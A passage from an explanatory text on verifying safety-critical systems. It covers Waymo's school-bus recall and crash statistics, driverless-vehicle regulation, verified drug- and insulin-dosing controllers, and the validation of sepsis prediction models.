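Few traffic rules are as clear as the American one about school buses. When a bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers must stop, and must then wait until the signals end. In the notation of the last section, the second half of the rule is:

G((stopped_for_bus ∧ signals_active) → stay)

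Applying this rule doesn't require anyone to decide how large a "safe gap" is or what counts as "reasonable". Yet Waymo's driverless taxis broke it repeatedly from September 2025, even after the company had updated the software in every car.

### Cars that stopped and set off again

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped at a school bus, then drove around its front and along its other side, passing close to children getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so similar incidents had very probably happened already.

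In December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Its explanation of the defect, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), comes down to four steps:

1. Waymo's software has a feature that stops the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses.
2. A release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do.
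3. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
4. The car then moved off while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The priority-vehicle feature was older than the August release and had not caused this behaviour before. Knight Capital's losses began similarly, when an update reactivated an old function that nobody had retested.

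A runtime guard could have prevented these incidents. Once the car had stopped for a school bus, the guard would block every command to move until the signals ended. Better perception would probably not have prevented them, because the cars were already stopping for the bus. Engineers could prove that no other feature overrides the guard, and the August release could not have invalidated that proof, because it would not depend on the prediction software. The guard would still need cameras that can detect when the signals end, and an exception for a police officer waving traffic on. Waymo's remedy has the same aim, with new software that ranks waiting for the bus above keeping out of its way.

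Testing the August release with a simulated bus that keeps its lights flashing for several minutes might also have exposed the fault. Instead, Waymo's engineers found it in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. They installed the fix between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known incident. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

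### Austin asks Waymo to stay away

Many of the reports came from the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras that record passing cars. By 20 November the district had documented 19 violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one of them the car set off while a student was crossing the street.

Five of the 19 came after Waymo told the district in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, so some of those five cars may not have had it yet. Waymo refused the district's demand that it keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

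On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office wrote to ask Waymo whether it would stop driving at those times, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. It said that its fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

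Every car already had the new software by then, so the recall changed nothing on the road. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Waymo has argued that recall procedures fit poorly with software that a company continually improves. But the recall put on record Waymo's statement that a particular update cured a particular defect, which NHTSA could later check. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (School Transportation News) reports that the Austin district had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

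### A wrong answer from Michigan

One of the January violations had a different cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in daylight and clear weather, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin met an oncoming school bus that had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out.

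The taxi was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which people elsewhere give a driverless car information or advice without driving it. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

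The guard described above would not have helped if it accepted the worker's answer that the signals were off, because its proof would have relied on a false reading, as with the water tank. Better perception would have made the question unnecessary, but as long as cars need to ask, the most direct remedy is a staff procedure.

A wrong "no" can send an empty taxi towards a child, which is far worse than the delay of a minute or so caused by a wrong "yes". Waymo could therefore require two workers to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. If each wrongly answers "no" once in 1,000 cases and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong once in a million. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because two people looking at the same unclear picture tend to make the same mistake. Engineers can prove that the software never releases the car without both answers,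 but measuring how often the answers are right requires records of real cases.

Waymo reports that an independent audit found its remote-assistance programme in line with industry best practice. A regulator could ask more specifically how often workers give wrong answers to questions that affect safety.

### Did the fix work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which every car had the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

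Neither statement shows how well the fix worked. The defective software was on the road for about nine weeks, and much more time has passed since then. If cars had passed 20 buses in those nine weeks and another 25 in the next 30 weeks of school, most incidents would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. The real numbers are not public, and NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

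Waymo's claim about citations is also weak evidence. The months since March include the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that reports from Atlanta depended on people happening to see the cars, without cameras like Austin's. Waymo's cars record what they do, so the company could publish how many stopped school buses they met each month and how many they passed illegally. Those figures would be better evidence than either statement.

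Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, says two fixes have failed and estimates very roughly that Waymo's record with school buses was ten times worse than that of human drivers. Waymo has maintained that its cars did better than people. The five drivers who passed the bus on 12 January illustrate how poor the human record is, but observations from one street on one morning are too limited to show which claim is right.

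NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents, so nobody outside Waymo can say how many of them a guard, better perception or better staff procedures would have prevented. Keeping the cars away from school buses would have prevented them whatever the cause.

### Limiting where and when a car drives

A self-driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. These can include the roads, weather, speed and time of day. Waymo describes its cars as Level 4, which means they do all the driving themselves, but only within their domain.

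The domain matters for verification because it can turn an assumption into something the operator enforces. A proof that assumes dry roads does not cover wet ones, but the assumption holds if the company keeps its cars in the depot when it rains. Austin demanded a limit of this kind, which would be unusually easy to enforce because the car would need only a clock, a school calendar and a map, and would not have to recognise a bus.

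Waymo has accepted such limits for other defects. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that slowed for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road but did not stop. By 20 April 2026, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall. Waymo also restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars might enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed, according to another NHTSA letter.

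The limit Austin wanted would have removed more than eight hours of service every school day. Koopman mentions less restrictive options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using school bus tracking apps to avoid the buses. The best argument for refusing the limit came from a reader of Koopman's article, who replied that worse behaviour in a few rare situations may be worth tolerating if driverless cars cause far fewer deaths and injuries overall. Taking the cars off the road could even increase injuries, because people would make many of the same trips with human drivers. This argument would not justify rejecting the less restrictive options, and it depends on how strong the evidence about crashes is.

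### How many miles a claim needs

Deaths are so rare that even a dangerous car may drive for years without one. Suppose a fleet drives n miles with no deaths, and its true rate is r deaths per mile. If deaths are independent and the rate is constant, the probability of seeing none is e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the fleet must drive far enough that a rate of r would produce no deaths at most 5% of the time:

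e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so rn ≥ ln 20 ≈ 3

Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no more than one per 100 million miles, a little better than the US average, would take about 300 million miles without a death. At the two million miles a week that Waymo was driving in October 2025, that would take almost three years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles.

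By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company does not publish a separate comparison of deaths, because its cars have not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

Software updates make the problem much harder. The release with the school-bus defect was in wide use for about eight weeks and roughly 16 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would show only that the death rate was below about 19 per 100 million miles. To reach 300 million miles with one version, Waymo would have to stop improving its software and leave known faults in place.

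### Crash comparisons with human drivers

Less serious crashes are more common, so they give useful results much sooner. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the five areas where it has driven most: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its figures up to June 2026, in crashes per million miles, are:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
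|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo's cars also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had.

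Waymo produced the comparison, and its researchers developed the method in journal papers. The crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires, and Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, reached a similar result from insurance claims. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars.

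Some of the choices in the comparison favour Waymo. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are missing. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.8, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Some Waymo cars are empty, so nobody inside can be hurt, although this doesn't affect the airbag figures. The comparison adjusts for where in each city Waymo drives, but not for the time of day. It leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. These limitations don't come close to explaining an 82% difference.

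The comparison has a limitation that matters more for the school-bus case, which is that it counts only crashes. No car hit anyone or anything in the incidents behind the recall, so the comparison omits those violations and gives a car that passes stopped buses without hitting anyone the same score as one that waits.

The figures also combine miles driven by every version of the software. Waymo defends this by arguing that researchers pool data from several manufacturers when they study automatic emergency braking, and that splitting the miles by version would make the results less certain. Koopman objects that if the school bus failures were new, the earlier miles were driven by different software and did not predict them. Waymo's recall report supports Koopman, since the behaviour appeared only with the August release, after the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles.

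The pooled figures are still good evidence that Waymo's way of developing and testing software has produced cars that injure far fewer people than human drivers do. They are weaker evidence about the safety of the next release. Waymo says the comparison is not meant to establish whether a system is safe enough. Waymo decides that before each release, using its own acceptance criteria and a safety case.

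### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. It adopted two texts, because in some countries an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale and in others, including the US, manufacturers certify their own. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and the summary in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must:

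- run a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the system's life, and have it audited
- present a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk
- test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible
- monitor the vehicles in use, record safety data and report on how they perform

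An automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. In March, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

A fixed list of tests covers only the situations its writers thought of, and developers can tune a car to pass it. Despite the school-bus defect, for example, Waymo's cars would have passed any test that ended once they had stopped for the bus. Monitoring in service is more likely to catch such a fault, and Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known incident. The drawback is that the authority has to judge a long argument written by the manufacturer, which requires experts and leaves more room for disagreement than a test result.

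Koopman would add tests for a few rules that are dangerous to break, including those on school buses, red lights and railway crossings. The tests would keep clearly incapable cars off the road and give NHTSA firmer grounds for a recall when a car later breaks one of these rules, though passing them would not prove that a car is safe. Such tests seem right for rules this clear. A test in which a school bus keeps its signals on for five minutes costs little, and an authority could require it again after every major update.

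### Approval in the United States and Britain

No US federal agency approves how a driverless car drives before it goes into service. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall, while states decide whether such cars may operate and on what terms. The US supported the new UN rules, and in January 2026 its representative said the government would publish the draft global text for public comment. But American companies will have to follow that text only if the US makes it part of its own law.

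The school-bus case shows how little pressure this system can put on a company in the meantime. Austin's tickets cost $300 each, so at the district's count of 1.5 violations a week, Waymo faced about $450 a week in fines. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and Koopman expects its final report to take one to two years. Koopman argues that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, and states could give driverless fleets penalty points in the same way. Enough points would force a company to stop driving in the conditions where its cars keep breaking the law.

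Britain has chosen to approve automated vehicles in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must set safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the authorities can fine the company or suspend the authorisation.

This standard is higher than the one in Waymo's comparison, because the average human crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo does use a stricter model in simulations, a driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger. Waymo cannot turn that model into a crash rate, since nobody knows how many miles people drive in that condition. British regulators will have the same difficulty if they want to put a number on their standard. But the standard's wording closely follows British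 law on careless driving, which courts apply to one piece of driving at a time without mileage statistics. A regulator could judge a driverless car's recorded mistakes in the same way.

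## Medical devices that dose: proving a limit on the drug

A device that doses a drug can have an exact requirement, such as keeping the concentration in the patient's blood below a stated level, whereas nobody can write down exactly what a careful driver does. The controller needs mainly one measurement, the current concentration. Doctors often know roughly what concentration is dangerous, and pharmacologists have equations that predict how the body absorbs and clears a drug. The problem resembles the water tank, with doses as the inflow and the kidneys as the drain. A dose is hard to remove once given, so the controller has to rule out an overdose before it gives the drug.

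### The largest safe dose

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) verifies a neural network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little may fail to stop the infection.

Their model treats the body as a single container of volume V. A patient swallows a dose D, which enters the blood at an absorption rate kₐ and leaves it at an elimination rate kₑ. After t hours, the dose contributes a concentration of

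C(t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

This rises while the body absorbs the drug, peaks at t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ), and then falls. The contributions of separate doses add up.

Suppose kₐ is 1 per hour, kₑ is 0.1 per hour and V is 50 L. The peak comes after 2.56 hours, when the bracket equals 0.774 − 0.077 = 0.697. Multiplying by kₐ/(kₐ − kₑ), which is 1/0.9, gives 0.774, so the dose adds at most 0.774 × D/50. If the limit is 20 mg/L and the patient's blood already contains 8 mg/L, the new dose may add up to 12 mg/L. The largest safe dose is therefore 12 × 50/0.774, or about 775 mg.

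This calculation slightly overestimates the peak because it adds the new dose's peak to the full 8 mg/L, although some of that drug will be gone by then. In the model, the concentration would peak at about 18.3 mg/L.

### From one dose to any number

The network must obey one rule: the current concentration plus the new dose's peak must not exceed the limit. The invariant is that the total concentration stays within the limit, and the proof goes from each dose to the next:

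1. Just before a dose, the total is within the limit.
2. If doses are at least t* apart, every earlier dose has passed its peak, so its contribution can only fall.
3. The new dose adds at most its own peak.
4. By the rule, the total therefore stays within the limit until the next dose, when the argument starts again.

Network verifiers cannot handle this whole argument because it involves exponentials and unlimited time. But once the patient's constants are fixed, the peak is a fixed multiple of the dose (0.0155 mg/L per milligram in the example), so the rule becomes a linear inequality. Sirman and colleagues gave the rule to Marabou, a network verifier, and proved the four-step argument in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). They used a language called Vehicle to translate one specification for both tools.

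The exponentials at the peak are usually irrational, so the specification replaces them with decimals that must never underestimate the peak. If kₐ is larger than kₑ, the fraction and the bracket are both positive, and it is safe to round e^(−kₑt\*) up and e^(−kₐt\*) down. If kₐ is smaller, both are negative, so their product is still positive but the rounding must be reversed. The explanation in *Vancomycert* swaps the signs of the two cases, but the specification in its appendix rounds correctly. The same mistake in the specification could have let an unsafe dose through, though the Rocq proof would probably have exposed it.

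The companion paper *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Marabou confirmed the rule for a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, for every concentration up to the limit, ages from 18 to 89, weights from 50 to 100 kg, and set ranges of temperature and white blood cell count. The Rocq proof has about 1,200 lines. Rocq accepts Marabou's answer without checking it, so a bug in Marabou or Vehicle could invalidate the result.

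Some details limit what the two proofs establish together:

- **Tiny doses.** The network always outputs a dose slightly above zero. Within 1% of the limit, Marabou showed only that the dose is below 0.001, which the researchers count as zero. The equipment must then actually give nothing.
- **Earlier treatment.** The theorem adds up only the doses that the controller gave. If a patient arrives with 8 mg/L from earlier treatment, about 2.4 mg/L is still there 12 hours later, but the theorem leaves it out. The same argument could include it, because leftover drug only declines.
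- **Test values.** The published specification uses kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5 and doses 2 time units apart. With these values, each dose falls to less than 1% of its peak before the next one, so the example hardly tests whether the drug builds up. The Rocq proof covers other values, but somebody would have to run Marabou again for each new set.

### When the patient differs from the model

Suppose the patient's true volume is 35 L instead of 50 L. The 775 mg dose then raises the concentration by up to 17.1 mg/L, bringing the sum to 25.1 mg/L. Because the earlier drug is declining, the actual peak is about 23.4 mg/L, which is still well above the limit of 20 mg/L. The proof didn't prevent this because it assumed the wrong volume.

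Sirman and colleagues adjusted the volume for age and weight when they simulated patients for training, but could not do so in the proof because the rule would no longer be linear. A hospital could assume the smallest plausible volume for everyone. At 35 L the largest safe dose is about 542 mg, so a patient whose volume is 50 L would get 30% less than the model allows. Blood tests after the first few doses would give a better estimate for each patient. But vancomycin can damage the kidneys that clear it, so the elimination rate may fall during treatment. If it halved in the example, the sum would reach 21.2 mg/L.

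The model also wrongly treats vancomycin as a swallowed drug. The gut absorbs very little of it, so hospitals give it through a vein for severe infections. If all 775 mg entered the blood at once, it would add 15.5 mg/L and bring the total to 23.5 mg/L. Hospitals infuse it slowly, which lowers the peak somewhat, but the formula for a swallowed dose still underestimates it. The correction is easy for an instant injection, where the largest safe dose in the example is 12 × 50 = 600 mg. More realistic models that divide the body into several compartments would take more work. Sirman and colleagues say their method suits any drug taken by mouth, and such a drug would have been a better example.

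The network learned from 50 simulated patients and no real ones, imitating the doses that a hand-written rule chose every 12 hours for 24 days. The researchers did not evaluate how well it treats infections, because they wanted only to show that a trained network could satisfy the rule.

### A target that doctors changed

The 20 mg/L limit is only an illustration. In 2009 a US guideline recommended keeping vancomycin at 15–20 mg/L at its lowest point, just before the next dose. Later studies linked this practice to more kidney damage, according to *Therapeutic drug monitoring in patients treated with vancomycin*. Since 2020 the guideline has instead recommended a daily exposure of 400–600 mg·h/L, or an average concentration of about 17 to 25 mg/L.

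A controller could obey the 20 mg/L limit and still miss this target. If the patient in the example receives the largest permitted dose every 12 hours, the doses settle at about 800 mg. Daily exposure is the daily dose divided by V × kₑ, or 1,600/5 = 320 mg·h/L, which is too low. Engineers could replace the limit with the newer target (2,000 to 3,000 mg a day for this patient) and prove that a controller stays within that range.

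Finding out which target is better for patients requires clinical evidence, which is still incomplete. *Association of vancomycin-induced acute kidney injury with trough versus AUC monitoring* reports that dosing by exposure has made treatment safer but has not consistently improved clinical outcomes. An older review, *Utilizing the Patient Care Process to Minimize the Risk of Vancomycin-Associated Nephrotoxicity*, found only one randomised trial of whether monitoring vancomycin levels prevents kidney damage. That trial had 70 patients, all with blood cancers, and most were also taking another drug that can harm the kidneys.

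### Proofs about blood glucose

Insulin is harder to dose than vancomycin because both too much and too little can be dangerous within hours or days. People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin. Many wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, and a program that connects the two is often called an artificial pancreas. The usual target is a glucose level between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

*Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) proves that its controller always keeps glucose in this range in a three-variable model of the body. When glucose is near 180, insulin must act strongly enough to outweigh the largest meal the model allows. When glucose is near 70, the pump has stopped, and the effect of the remaining insulin must be weak enough for glucose to recover.

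Singh and colleagues then tried the controller on a more realistic simulator with 13 variables. Six virtual patients ate three meals a day, and on average their glucose was in range 93.4% of the time and too high for the rest. It never fell below 70 mg/dL. This is a good result, since doctors usually aim for at least 70% of the time in range, but it falls short of the "always" in the theorem. They still want to add the delays in insulin absorption and glucose measurement to their model.

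A neural network can predict glucose with low average error and still be unreliable. In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead, with a typical error of only 3 mg/dL. They then used a verifier to check properties such as "enough insulin brings glucose below a set level" over the full range of their data, and it found violations of every one. Some of the properties may have been unrealistic, since a real person who starts with very high glucose would not reach a set level within 30 minutes either. Several narrower versions held, though sometimes for one network and not for another.

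### A small trusted core for an insulin pump

*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) therefore limits the insulin that a neural network can deliver instead of trying to prove how glucose levels will change. Every five minutes, two programs each suggest a dose. The simple one, which is the trusted part of a Simplex design, uses only the current glucose level and the insulin still active in the body. The other is a neural network designed to anticipate meals.

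A guard compares how much insulin each program would have delivered over the last three hours. The network's total may be higher by at most three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount a person needs even without eating. For someone who needs one unit an hour, that is three units. Venugopalan and colleagues reason that all correct programs must deliver the same total in the end, because food determines how much insulin a person needs. A good network does better by delivering some of it earlier. If the expected meal never comes, the glucose the body produces should use up the extra insulin over the next three hours.

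They tested the guard on 21 virtual patients, including with a malicious network that gave ten times the right dose:

| Controller | Average time in range |
|---|---|
| Simple program alone | 82.5% |
| Network without the guard | 88.4% |
| Network with the guard | 86.8% |
| Malicious network without the guard | 0% |
| Malicious network with the guard | 78.2% |

The guard kept most of the network's benefit, and with it in place, an attack that would probably have been fatal resulted in mediocre treatment instead. It does not guarantee that glucose stays above 70, and the researchers acknowledge that a wrong prediction could still push glucose too low.

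The verified part is small, with 25 lines in its main dosing function, compared with 1,192 in OpenAPS, an existing open-source system. The researchers translated the critical code from Swift into Dafny, proved it there, and found nine bugs. All nine were outside the core algorithms, in parts that had seemed less important, such as user settings, but that affected the core in subtle ways. They copied the corrections back into Swift by hand and used tests to check that the two versions matched, so the proof does not strictly apply to the code on the phone.

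The system also checks whether the body responds as expected. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than predicted, the pump stops delivering insulin. If this lasts more than two hours, the system alerts the user and switches to manual control. Venugopalan and colleagues call the expected response a "biological invariant", but it failed 9% of the time in 90 days of one user's data. They reviewed one week in detail and traced all five of the longer violations to exercise. The check tests the environment model during use, as does the check that Mitsch and Platzer proposed for physical systems.

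Seven people used GlucOS, but only one used it to deliver insulin. During a week with the network in control, this person's time in range was 97.2%, up from 96.3% with the simple program, and time below 70 fell from 0.67% to zero. For two months, the other six used only its low-glucose warnings, and their average time below 70 fell from 2.7% to 1.6%. These results are encouraging, but one person's week is weak evidence of how the network would treat other people.

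The design also assumes that nobody has tampered with the sensor or the pump hardware, and the proof assumes that the sensor's errors stay within the manufacturer's stated bounds. If the true glucose level is 80 and the sensor reads 200, the network and the simple program will both suggest too much insulin, so limiting the difference between them does not protect the patient. The check on the body's response uses the same sensor and, like the equivalent check on the water tank, would miss a constant error.

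### Earlier work on pacemakers and pumps

Researchers had verified simpler medical devices long before this. In 2007 McMaster University challenged them to verify a pacemaker, using a specification that Boston Scientific had released for one of its older models. *End to End Verification and Validation with SPIN* (2013) describes one response, which modelled the heart as well as the device. *Towards the Emulation of the Cardiac Conduction System for Pacemaker Testing* (2016) points out that simplified heart models are often over-approximations, so researchers have to check any problem they find against a more detailed model. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) reports that verification also found faults in the design of a generic pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) used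 model checking in part of a safety case for 20 versions of an infusion pump. Much of this research used models or prototypes, not devices on sale.

### Trials, labels and reports of harm

A clinical trial tests the whole loop, including the parts of the body that the model leaves out. In a six-month US trial published in 2019, 112 people with type 1 diabetes used an automated insulin system, while 56 used a sensor and a pump without the automation. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with the automation and stayed at 59% without it. According to Bagheri and colleagues, the most important requirement of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for such systems is that they not make episodes of high or low glucose more frequent or more severe. A trial can test this directly by comparing groups of patients, although even a good trial may be too small to reveal rare failures.

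A device's label lists the assumptions its users have to maintain. Dexcom, whose sensors GlucOS uses, warns people not to rely on them while taking hydroxyurea, a treatment for sickle cell disease and some cancers. The drug makes the readings too high, which could lead an automated system to give too much insulin. The warning protects patients only if they or their doctors read and follow it, so a system that prompted users about hydroxyurea before starting would be safer.

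Reports of harm can reveal problems after a device goes on sale. In November 2025 Abbott warned that about three million of its glucose sensors in the US might read too low. It had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected. Falsely low readings can lead people to eat too much sugar or go without insulin they need, and a proof that a pump never gives too much insulin would not protect them from either.

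Software outside the dosing program can also interrupt treatment. In 2024 the FDA announced the recall of a phone app for Tandem's insulin pumps. The app kept crashing and restarting, and the extra communication with the pump drained its battery. If the pump shut down, it stopped delivering insulin. Tandem had received 224 reports of injuries and none of deaths. A proof about the size of each dose would not have covered battery drain, though engineers could have tested the pump with an app that crashed repeatedly.

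People don't report every injury, and the number of reports alone does not give the rate of harm. Reports are more useful when investigators know what the manufacturer assumed. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of a company that sells verification, recommends listing unproved properties and unmet assumptions in the device's risk file. With such a list, an investigator who reads about an unexplained overdose could start by checking the assumptions about the sensor.

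## Medical AI that diagnoses and predicts: evidence, drift and clinicians

Engineers can prove that a dosing controller stays within a limit set in milligrams per litre. For software that reads scans or predicts illness, the obvious requirement is that the diagnosis is right, but nobody can define this exactly in terms of the software's inputs, just as nobody can exactly define a pedestrian in a camera image. Anyone who had such a definition of a correct diagnosis could run it as the diagnostic program.

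Developers compare the software's answers with a reference, such as a biopsy or the verdict of an expert panel. But doctors usually take biopsies only from patients they already suspect of having the disease, and experts disagree. If two radiologists give different answers on 10 of 100 scans, no program can agree with both on more than 90. Even a correct diagnosis helps the patient only if it leads to better treatment, which depends on what the doctor does next.

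### Two definitions of sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are ambiguous. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test covering 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. At the alert level the researchers examined, the model:

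- missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%
- raised alerts in 6,971 stays, only about 12% of which involved sepsis
- identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics

A common overall measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

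The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap to the definition of sepsis. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes were too imprecise to matter to patients. A proof that used Epic's definition would not have covered patients whose sepsis nobody recognised.

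### A guarantee about lists of diagnoses

Some guarantees, such as local robustness, don't require a definition of the disease. For scans, as for other images, a verifier can prove that small changes to the pixels never change the network's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the 1990s, gives a statistical guarantee instead. The software lists several possible diagnoses, and the list contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Suppose a model assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis, and a hospital has 99 past patients with known diagnoses whose records the developers did not use in training.

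1. For each of the 99 patients, subtract the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. A high score means the model did badly.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For each new patient, list every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis the model considers at least 15% likely.

If the model gives a new patient an 80% chance of pneumonia and less than 15% for everything else, the list contains only pneumonia. If it gives pneumonia 45%, heart failure 35% and a blood clot 20%, the list contains all three.

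This works because the new patient and the other 99 can be treated as one group of 100. If the order of the patients carries no information, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, ignoring ties. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the correct diagnosis is on the list. In general, with n past patients and a permitted error rate α, the hospital uses the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

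The argument works for any model, but a bad model produces long lists. The argument also assumes the recorded diagnosis is correct. If a hospital calibrated a model on billing codes, the 90% guarantee would apply to the billing code rather than the patient's actual condition.

### When the patients change

The assumption about order, called exchangeability, holds if the past and new patients are independent random draws from the same population, but distribution shift breaks it.

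Suppose the list contains the correct diagnosis for 95% of patients with the common form of a disease, but for only 45% of patients with an unusual form. If 10% of patients have the unusual form, overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, as promised. If the hospital starts to receive difficult cases from elsewhere and their share rises to 30%, coverage falls to 80%. The software gives no warning, because it cannot detect which lists are wrong.

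The example also shows that the original 90% was only an average, so it doesn't guarantee the same rate for patients with the unusual form. If doctors can identify a group in advance, the hospital can calibrate separately for it. The lists for that group may then be longer and less useful, a trade-off like those between measures of fairness in lending. Staff can deal with shift by recalibrating on recent patients, but some diagnoses take months to confirm.

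Epic's first sepsis model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### The second sepsis model

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. To compare the sites, they set the alert level at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

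| Health system | AUC | Alert level (0–100) | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. But alert levels still differ so much between sites that Michigan would have missed far more cases if it had used Emory's.

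Sepsis is rare, so even at MetroHealth, which had the highest AUC, about four out of five flagged patients did not develop it. Among 10,000 visits there, about 180 involve sepsis, and the model flags 108 of them. It also wrongly flags 4% of the other 9,820, which is 393 visits.

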